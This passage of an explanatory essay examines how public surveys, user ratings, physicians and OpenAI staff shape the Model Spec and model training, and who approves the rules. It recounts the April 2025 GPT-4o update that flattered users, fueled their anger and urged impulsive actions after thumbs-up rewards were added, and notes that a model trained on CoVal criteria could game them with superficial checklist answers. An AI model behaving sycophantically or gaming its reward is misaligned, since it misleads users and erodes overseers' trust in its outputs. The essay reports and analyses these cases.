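OpenAI sorted proposals into changes of principle and clarifications, for cases where the Spec's principles already supported what participants wanted but its wording was ambiguous. The adopted change with the best public record is a clarification on political content. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of the August report, gives the old and new wording. The old text allowed general persuasive political content that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text allows such content for "an unspecified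 or broad audience", and adds that this applies to any topic, politician or party.

OpenAI released its next version of the Spec on September 12. In its *Model Release Notes*, the company credited "several other improvements" to public input gathered through collective alignment but did not list them. The new political wording does appear in the October version.

It changed little in OpenAI's own examples. Under the version that OpenAI (2025) published in February, the assistant would already write a persuasive speech for a candidate and refuse to write a letter playing on a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. Both outcomes are the same in October. The refusal now includes a reason and an offer to write an untargeted letter, but this fits a separate change in refusal style that OpenAI announced in the same September update.

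Two other passages in the October version match the survey's findings. One is a new example in which the assistant agrees to write a paragraph criticizing "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people as outdated and harmful. The other is an instruction to respond supportively to indirect hints of suicide. OpenAI did not link either passage to the survey in its release notes, and it was also expanding its mental health guidance that autumn, so the match may be a coincidence.

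OpenAI turned down or postponed at least two proposals that would have changed what a model may do, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) and OwnYourAI. Many participants wanted models to write more tailored political content, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of large-scale, individualized political targeting. Many also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but said safeguards needed more research and product work.

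The October Spec is consistent with both decisions. It still bars tailored political persuasion at the Root level. It also still bars erotica by default, but at the System level, where OpenAI can vary a rule by a user's age. OpenAI had already written in February that it was exploring the idea of allowing erotica, after many users and developers asked for a "grown-up mode", so the idea did not come from the survey.

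Where the public record is clear, the survey helped OpenAI express a rule it already had, and OpenAI kept its position when participants wanted something different. It had a good reason to do so on political targeting, because someone who ranks four replies to one request for a persuasive letter isn't thinking about what happens when a campaign sends a million such letters. But OpenAI could have explained that risk to participants and asked them again, much as the Collective Dialogues team took its draft policies back to the public in 2023. OpenAI itself wrote that participants had judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on a model, and that better methods would give people more context and time to deliberate.

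A change to the Spec also affects users only as far as models follow it. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied with the Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These rates cover the whole document, so they don't measure how well models follow the passages that came from the survey. In its notes on the Spec updates of October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI credits no further changes to collective alignment.

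### What the 80% agreement measures

Participants never saw the Model Spec, so the 80% figure measures their agreement with a model's interpretation of it, not their approval of the Spec itself. OpenAI cited the instruction that models should generally fulfill requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum", which different readers could use to justify different rankings. It concluded that an unbiased reading of the Spec "isn't feasible".

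OpenAI had also trained the ranker, GPT-5 Thinking, on human preference data before giving it the Spec, and acknowledged that this training probably influenced the rankings. The model might have agreed with participants often even without the Spec, because it had learned which answers people tend to like. OpenAI could test this by having the same model rank the answers with no Spec, or with a very different one, but the August report gives no such comparison.

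The January 2026 dataset offers a rough substitute. OpenAI scored the original answers against criteria that participants had rated or written themselves, and the scores matched the crowd's order on only 61% of pairs. It would be odd if OpenAI's rules captured participants' preferences much better than the participants' own criteria did. The 61% and 80% figures may not measure agreement in the same way, and adding up criteria is cruder than asking a reasoning model for a judgment. Still, the gap is what one would expect if much of the 80% came from the ranker's earlier training.

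OpenAI's choice of requests probably lowered agreement, because it picked topics on which it expected people to differ. Most of the prompts behind InstructGPT's agreement rates were uncontroversial. Asking for answers from several points of view also reduced the risk of offering people too narrow a choice of answers, a problem Zhang and colleagues had found in ordinary sampling.

Their study, released as the Community Alignment dataset, also shows why 80% agreement with the ranker does not mean that people get the answers they want 80% of the time. Participants' preferences varied far more than the answers models wrote freely, and those answers matched fewer than half of those preferences. OpenAI's ranker only had to put four existing answers in order, and a participant who disliked all four still had to rank one first.

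The sample for each request was also small, averaging about 17 people after OpenAI cleaned the data. If opinion on a request were evenly divided, a random sample of that size could miss the true split by about 24 percentage points in either direction. Averages over hundreds of requests are much steadier, but they can't show what people want on a specific dispute or correct for who took part. OpenAI listed the English requirement as a source of selection bias and called the sample small relative to the world's population.

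OpenAI acknowledged most of these problems. It wrote that it had not checked its final proposals with participants, and that an update process with many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy". It also focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later work.

### CoVal and the reasons behind people's rankings

A ranking shows which answer someone preferred but not why. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports the reasons, which OpenAI had collected in the same survey. For each request, participants saw six ready-made criteria for a good answer and rated each from −10 (the model should avoid it) to +10 (the model should do it). They could also add their own criteria, which nobody else rated.

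Language models filtered out entries that were unclear, irrelevant or self-contradictory, such as "be neutral and take a position on one side". This left 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria. The full version of the dataset keeps all of them, including criteria that conflict with each other. The core version has at most four criteria per request, which language models and human reviewers selected for high ratings and compatibility.

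The core version omits some of what participants wanted. In one example, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead wants to avoid hiring them without being sued. In the full version, participants on average favored both a clear moral objection and a neutral tone that doesn't scold, but the core version includes neither. Its four criteria are that the model should warn of legal penalties, challenge the stereotype, mention the business case for women in leadership and avoid encouraging men-only job advertisements. A model could meet all four whether or not it lectured the manager, which is where participants' wishes conflicted. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views in the sample.

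To score an answer with the full version, they add up the criteria it satisfies:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i \in \text{satisfied}} \bar{r}_i \, n_i^{1/4}$$

Here $\bar{r}_i$ is the average rating of criterion $i$, $n_i$ is the number of people who rated it, and $M$ is the highest score any answer could achieve. If 16 people give a criterion an average of +6, it counts for 12 points, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. A criterion that only its author rated, at +8, counts for 8. Adding up the ratings instead would give the first criterion 96 points. The fourth root therefore gives considerable weight to a single person's idea, while still favoring the ready-made criteria that many people rated.

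Averaging can also hide disagreement. If eight people rate a criterion +8 and another eight rate it −8, the average is zero and the criterion drops out of the score, as if nobody cared about it. The disagreement is still visible in the full dataset.

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores in a second study with 982 people and 140 of the requests. Of these people, 685 had taken the original survey and 297 were new recruits from 31 countries. Participants ranked three answers to each request. One was the original crowd's favorite, another was a rewrite of it that incorporated up to three more criteria, and the third was a rewrite meant only to be generally clearer and more helpful. The third answer was a useful control because people might prefer any rewrite to the original.

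Individual participants preferred the answer with the higher score in a little over 60% of comparisons, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, on 75% of pairs with the full version and 76% with the core version. Combining many people's rankings cancels out some individual differences, so a score can predict the group's ranking fairly well and still often be wrong about its members. The test covered only about a seventh of the requests.

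The researchers then scored several models in the GPT-5 family. All scored well above 50%, which they described as generally meeting two of the four core criteria. An internal version that complied more often with harmful requests scored lowest.

One of their published examples raises doubts about the grading. A parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One core criterion is a neutral tone without personal opinions, and another is affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. These are hard to satisfy together, yet GPT-5 Chat received credit for both. Its reply urged kindness and left a blank for the family's own belief, but did not affirm that the relationships are equally legitimate.

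OpenAI could in principle use CoVal to train models directly on public input, by rewarding a model for each criterion its answers meet. That would be closer to the team's first task from 2024 than rewording the Spec is. But Hitzig and colleagues do not report that OpenAI trained any released model on the dataset. They present it mainly as a tool for diagnosis and research, including controlled training experiments, and warn that a model trained to maximize its score on the criteria could learn to write long, checklist-like answers that meet them only superficially.

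## Users, experts and staff in 2025 and 2026, and who approves the rules

OpenAI collects judgments from many more people than the thousand or so it surveyed. ChatGPT's users rate its answers with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, physicians write criteria for good medical advice, and OpenAI's staff write the rules. The users' ratings had their most visible effect in April 2025, when they helped make a new version of ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

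### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

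OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. InstructGPT was trained with a single reward model, but by 2025 OpenAI was combining many reward signals. These included whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, followed the Model Spec, and was liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

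Each change had looked beneficial by itself. A made-up example shows how that is possible. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point below a frank one on the main signal, and each of two changes moves the total 0.6 points in the flattering answer's favor. The frank answer still leads by 0.4 with either change alone, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 with both. If the two answers start out equally likely and the penalty $\beta$ is 0.1, as in the earlier 60/40 example, the odds are about 55 to 1 against the flattering answer with either change alone and about 7 to 1 in its favor with both.

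A thumbs-up also differs from a labeler's ranking. InstructGPT's labelers followed written instructions and compared several answers to someone else's request, while a ChatGPT user usually rates one answer to their own question and may give a thumbs-up simply because they enjoy being told they are right. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

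Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on both InstructGPT and Democratic Fine-Tuning, went further in a comment in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, calling it risky to include thumbs-up data at all because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still considered the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That seems right for broken code or a wrong date, but much less so for advice on whether to quit a job.

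Users influenced the decision to launch as well. OpenAI had given the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use, and they seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users, and later called this "the wrong call". The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured it.

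Afterward, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over issues such as deception or personality even when A/B tests looked good, and to giving hands-on testing more weight. It also planned to let interested users try some models early and comment on them. On balance, these changes moved influence from users to staff. This is a sensible response to flattery, but the episode is weak evidence against consulting the public, because OpenAI had measured how people reacted to individual answers and had not asked them whether ChatGPT should flatter its users. User feedback also helped alert the company over that weekend.

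### Physicians and mental health clinicians

OpenAI has consulted experts most extensively on health. HealthBench, which it released in May 2025, tests models on 5,000 health conversations. According to National Law Review's *HealthBench*, 262 physicians from 26 specialties, who had practiced in 60 countries, helped build it. They defined what the test should measure and wrote rubrics, lists of criteria that a model uses to grade each answer. They also checked the model's grades against human judgment. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, Nigam Shah, a Stanford researcher who works on a similar test called MedHELM, called grading against physicians' criteria "a very good way" to evaluate models.

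The physicians also wrote their own answers. Those written without AI assistance scored lower than the most advanced models' answers, although the physicians could improve on the answers of older models. When a model already writes better answers than the experts, by the experts' own criteria, it has less to learn from imitating them, and the experts influence it mainly by deciding what counts as a good answer.

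HealthBench is an evaluation. Its scores can affect what users get by helping developers decide which faults to fix and which version to release, but they do not themselves change a model. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* attributes the progress of GPT-5.5 Instant partly to evaluation work led by physicians, who review sample answers, describe ideal behavior and identify failures.

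In mental health, experts had a more direct part in changing the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 mental health experts helped teach ChatGPT's default model to recognize distress, calm a conversation down and point people toward professional care. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails*, the clinicians received over 1,800 model responses and gave guidance on safer behavior. OpenAI said that answers that fell short of its desired behavior became 65% to 80% less common. It measured this with expert review and its internal guides to ideal and undesired behavior, so the figure reflects OpenAI's standard and doesn't measure how the people in those conversations fared.

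OpenAI has good reason to rely on experts here. It estimates that only 0.07% to 0.15% of users have conversations of this kind in a given week, so a random sample of 1,000 users would include about one such person. These users' ratings could also mislead, since someone in a manic episode may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that encourages the mania.

OpenAI has since expanded this work. Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional* reports that physician advisers have reviewed more than 700,000 health-related responses. Before releasing ChatGPT for Clinicians in 2026, OpenAI had clinicians test 6,924 conversations. They rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, or all but about 28. Psychiatrists and psychologists have also helped OpenAI decide when ChatGPT should create "safety summaries", which carry context from earlier conversations into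 later ones, and how long it should use them.

A psychiatrist can judge how long a past crisis remains relevant to someone's safety, but privacy also matters in deciding whether a chatbot should remember the crisis at all, and patients may see that differently from their doctors. OpenAI chooses both the experts and the questions it asks them.

### Training on the text of the rules

For some kinds of behavior, OpenAI no longer needs people to judge individual answers. In December 2024 it introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches reasoning models the text of its safety policies. A model receives a request together with the relevant policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and writes an answer. A second model with the same policy grades the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones. OpenAI then removes the policy from the requests and trains the model on these examples, so that it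 learns to recall the policy without being shown it. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a grading model with access to the policy provides the reward by scoring further answers.

Using a model to grade answers against a written policy gives the people who write the policy more influence and labelers less. InstructGPT's researchers also wrote instructions, but 40 labelers had to interpret them, and a labeler who thought a rule was wrong could rank answers against it. A grading model told to apply a policy adds no such disagreement. The views of people who dislike the policy never enter the data, so there is no 60/40 split for training to exaggerate.

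Labelers still have some influence. Models that interpret policies have usually learned from human preferences first, as OpenAI acknowledged about the ranker in its 2025 survey. When a policy is vague, the grader also has to supply what the policy leaves out. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that deliberative alignment is not a complete solution, and that instruction-following, safety limits and personality often need different training techniques.

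Written rules are easier to criticize than the habits of 40 mostly anonymous contractors, but the public can see only some of the rules. OpenAI says that the Model Spec is a guide to its most important decisions about behavior and that it does not include every distinction in its internal policies.

### How OpenAI approves changes to the Model Spec

According to the same March 2026 account, anyone at OpenAI can comment on the Spec or propose a change, and "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final version. Dozens of people have contributed text, and many more have given input from research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal, communications and other departments. OpenAI says a wide range of reviewers improves the result because nobody can keep in mind every behavior, the whole training process and all the consequences. It also says reviewers can often reach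 consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely.

In this account, everyone who approves the rules is inside OpenAI. People outside the company can send comments, and public feedback is one of four regular sources of updates. The others are problems that staff find during development, changes in OpenAI's safety and behavior policies, and new products or capabilities. OpenAI says it has made many changes in response to feedback forms, published criticism and "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs", but doesn't say which changes came from which source.

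Outsiders also tend to learn about a rule late. OpenAI describes much of the work of writing the Spec as "translation", in which staff turn existing work on behavior, safety and policy into simpler language. The Spec is usually meant to describe how OpenAI's models should behave now or within the next three months. By the time a rule appears in it, OpenAI has often settled the underlying policy and may already be training models to follow it. Public criticism can still lead to a revision, but that differs from taking part in the original decision.

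OpenAI argues that these decisions would be necessary even with a highly intelligent model. It says the model couldn't work out the right behavior from a goal such as "be helpful and safe", because intelligence alone doesn't settle which trade-offs to make between values. OpenAI adds that if that goal were the only rule, the model would decide what to refuse and people would have no way to debate it. This is a strong argument for having written rules, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's employees should be the ones to approve them.

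### The October 2026 revision and people "in control"

OpenAI issued a major revision of the Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five values that now organize the Spec: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says it made the change because more capable models need to exercise judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

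The revision does not change OpenAI's role. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the company writes the Spec, sets boundaries and trains models to respect them. Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI asked the public where they disagree with the new balance. Neither report mentions a change that OpenAI credited to earlier public input, though a short news item could easily leave that out.

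The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He reports that the Spec is still the only source of Root-level rules. But some of the smaller edits involve choices about values. OpenAI moved the principle on controlling and communicating side effects from the Root level to the User level, where a user can explicitly override it. It also dropped the sections "Love humanity" and "Be curious" as part of retiring its style guidance. Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity is not a style, and would have given both principles more authority. A public panel could discuss questions like this without technical training.

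With the detailed style rules gone, GPT is supposed to adapt its style to what people prefer. But while users can ask it to take a side, the Spec now says it should not take one just because it thinks they want to hear it. The Spec now also warns that a model which "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines human agency. For instance, GPT may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but should leave the decision to the user.

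In early November, Free Press Journal's *People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, had warned against surrendering decisions to advanced AI. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*, Altman told the New York Times on November 18 that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agreed that giving AI control would be a "terrible idea", though they differed on the risks and safeguards.

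On November 30 the two published a joint statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Its two proposed principles, quoted in a commentary by Downes (2026), are that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. Downes considered this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

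In these statements, control by people mainly means control by humans rather than by AI. Neither principle would give the public a formal say in the rules for how a company's models behave, so a company could satisfy both while its own employees continued to approve every rule. The statement describes competition as a way to give people choice and prevent a concentration of power, and people who dislike one company's rules can switch to another's model. But switching does not help people who are affected by others' use of a model, a group that the InstructGPT researchers had already identified as having little influence.

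### Calls for a say outside OpenAI's control

Hélène Landemore is a political scientist at Yale whom OpenAI thanked in its 2024 report on the Democratic Inputs grants. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay written with Audrey Tang, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the leading labs and national governments.

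The essay is about how fast AI should advance. It compares the race between companies, and the one between the United States and China, to a stag hunt. In this game, hunters catch a stag if they all cooperate, but any hunter can leave to catch a hare, and then the others get nothing. Each hunter prefers the stag and settles for the hare only after losing faith in the rest. Suppose the stag is worth 3 to each hunter and the hare 1. With one partner, staying is the better choice if the chance that the partner stays is above one in three. With four partners who decide independently, each must be at least 76% likely to stay, because $0.76^4$ is about one-third. Cooperation among several labs therefore requires a good deal of trust.

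Landemore and Tang argue that this trust requires verification and a witness every side finds credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators inside, but if the labs engage the evaluators and define the thresholds, rivals have little reason to feel reassured. A version of this argument also applies to the Model Spec, because OpenAI ran its 2025 survey itself and decided which proposals to adopt. People who distrust the company therefore have no independent reason to trust the outcome. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Landemore, 2026), Landemore argues more broadly that elected officials, technical experts and AI companies should not decide AI's purpose and limits alone. One alternative she discusses is sortition, choosing decision-makers by lot.

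In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026), Mackenzie Austin asks AI companies to honor their stated commitment to democratic governance. Austin's main example is Altman's remark that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and for people having agency. Austin writes that nobody elected Altman to make that choice and that most people would reject it. Austin cites polls in which 63% of Americans favor a pause in AI development and data center construction, and 86% would support independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down.

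Austin is also skeptical of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up to coordinate safety testing and incident reports. The companies modeled it on the organization through which American brokers regulate themselves. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees the brokers' organization, while no government agency oversees the new AI body.

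The polls support Austin on the pace and oversight of AI, but they don't show that the public wants stricter models in general. People's views on data centers are a poor guide to what they want from a chatbot. Many participants in OpenAI's 2025 survey were more permissive than the company on erotica and tailored political content.

OpenAI defends its current approach first by pointing out that users and developers can override most of the Spec. It also says it restricts intellectual freedom only where it considers this necessary for everyone who uses the models. Customization gives people a lot of control over the answers they get themselves, but none over the firm limits or over what a model will do for somebody else.

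The company also argues that publishing the rules makes it accountable, because people can tell whether a behavior they dislike is a mistake or a deliberate choice. The sycophancy episode supports this, since anyone could check that flattery went against the Spec. Some of the rules bind OpenAI itself. It has promised never to use its hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity, and says it doesn't intend to optimize answers for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. The InstructGPT researchers had worried about this kind of conflict of interest. The promise about hidden instructions is one of the Spec's "red lines", which Mowshowitz found unchanged in October 2026, though OpenAI can rewrite them whenever it likes.

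OpenAI's other reason is that individual preferences don't reveal every risk, such as the risk of the political targeting it refused to allow in 2025. But members of a citizens' assembly hear evidence and question experts before they decide, so they could consider that risk too. OpenAI has a good reason not to act directly on a quick survey, but that reason is much weaker when applied to giving a well-informed public body some authority over the rules.
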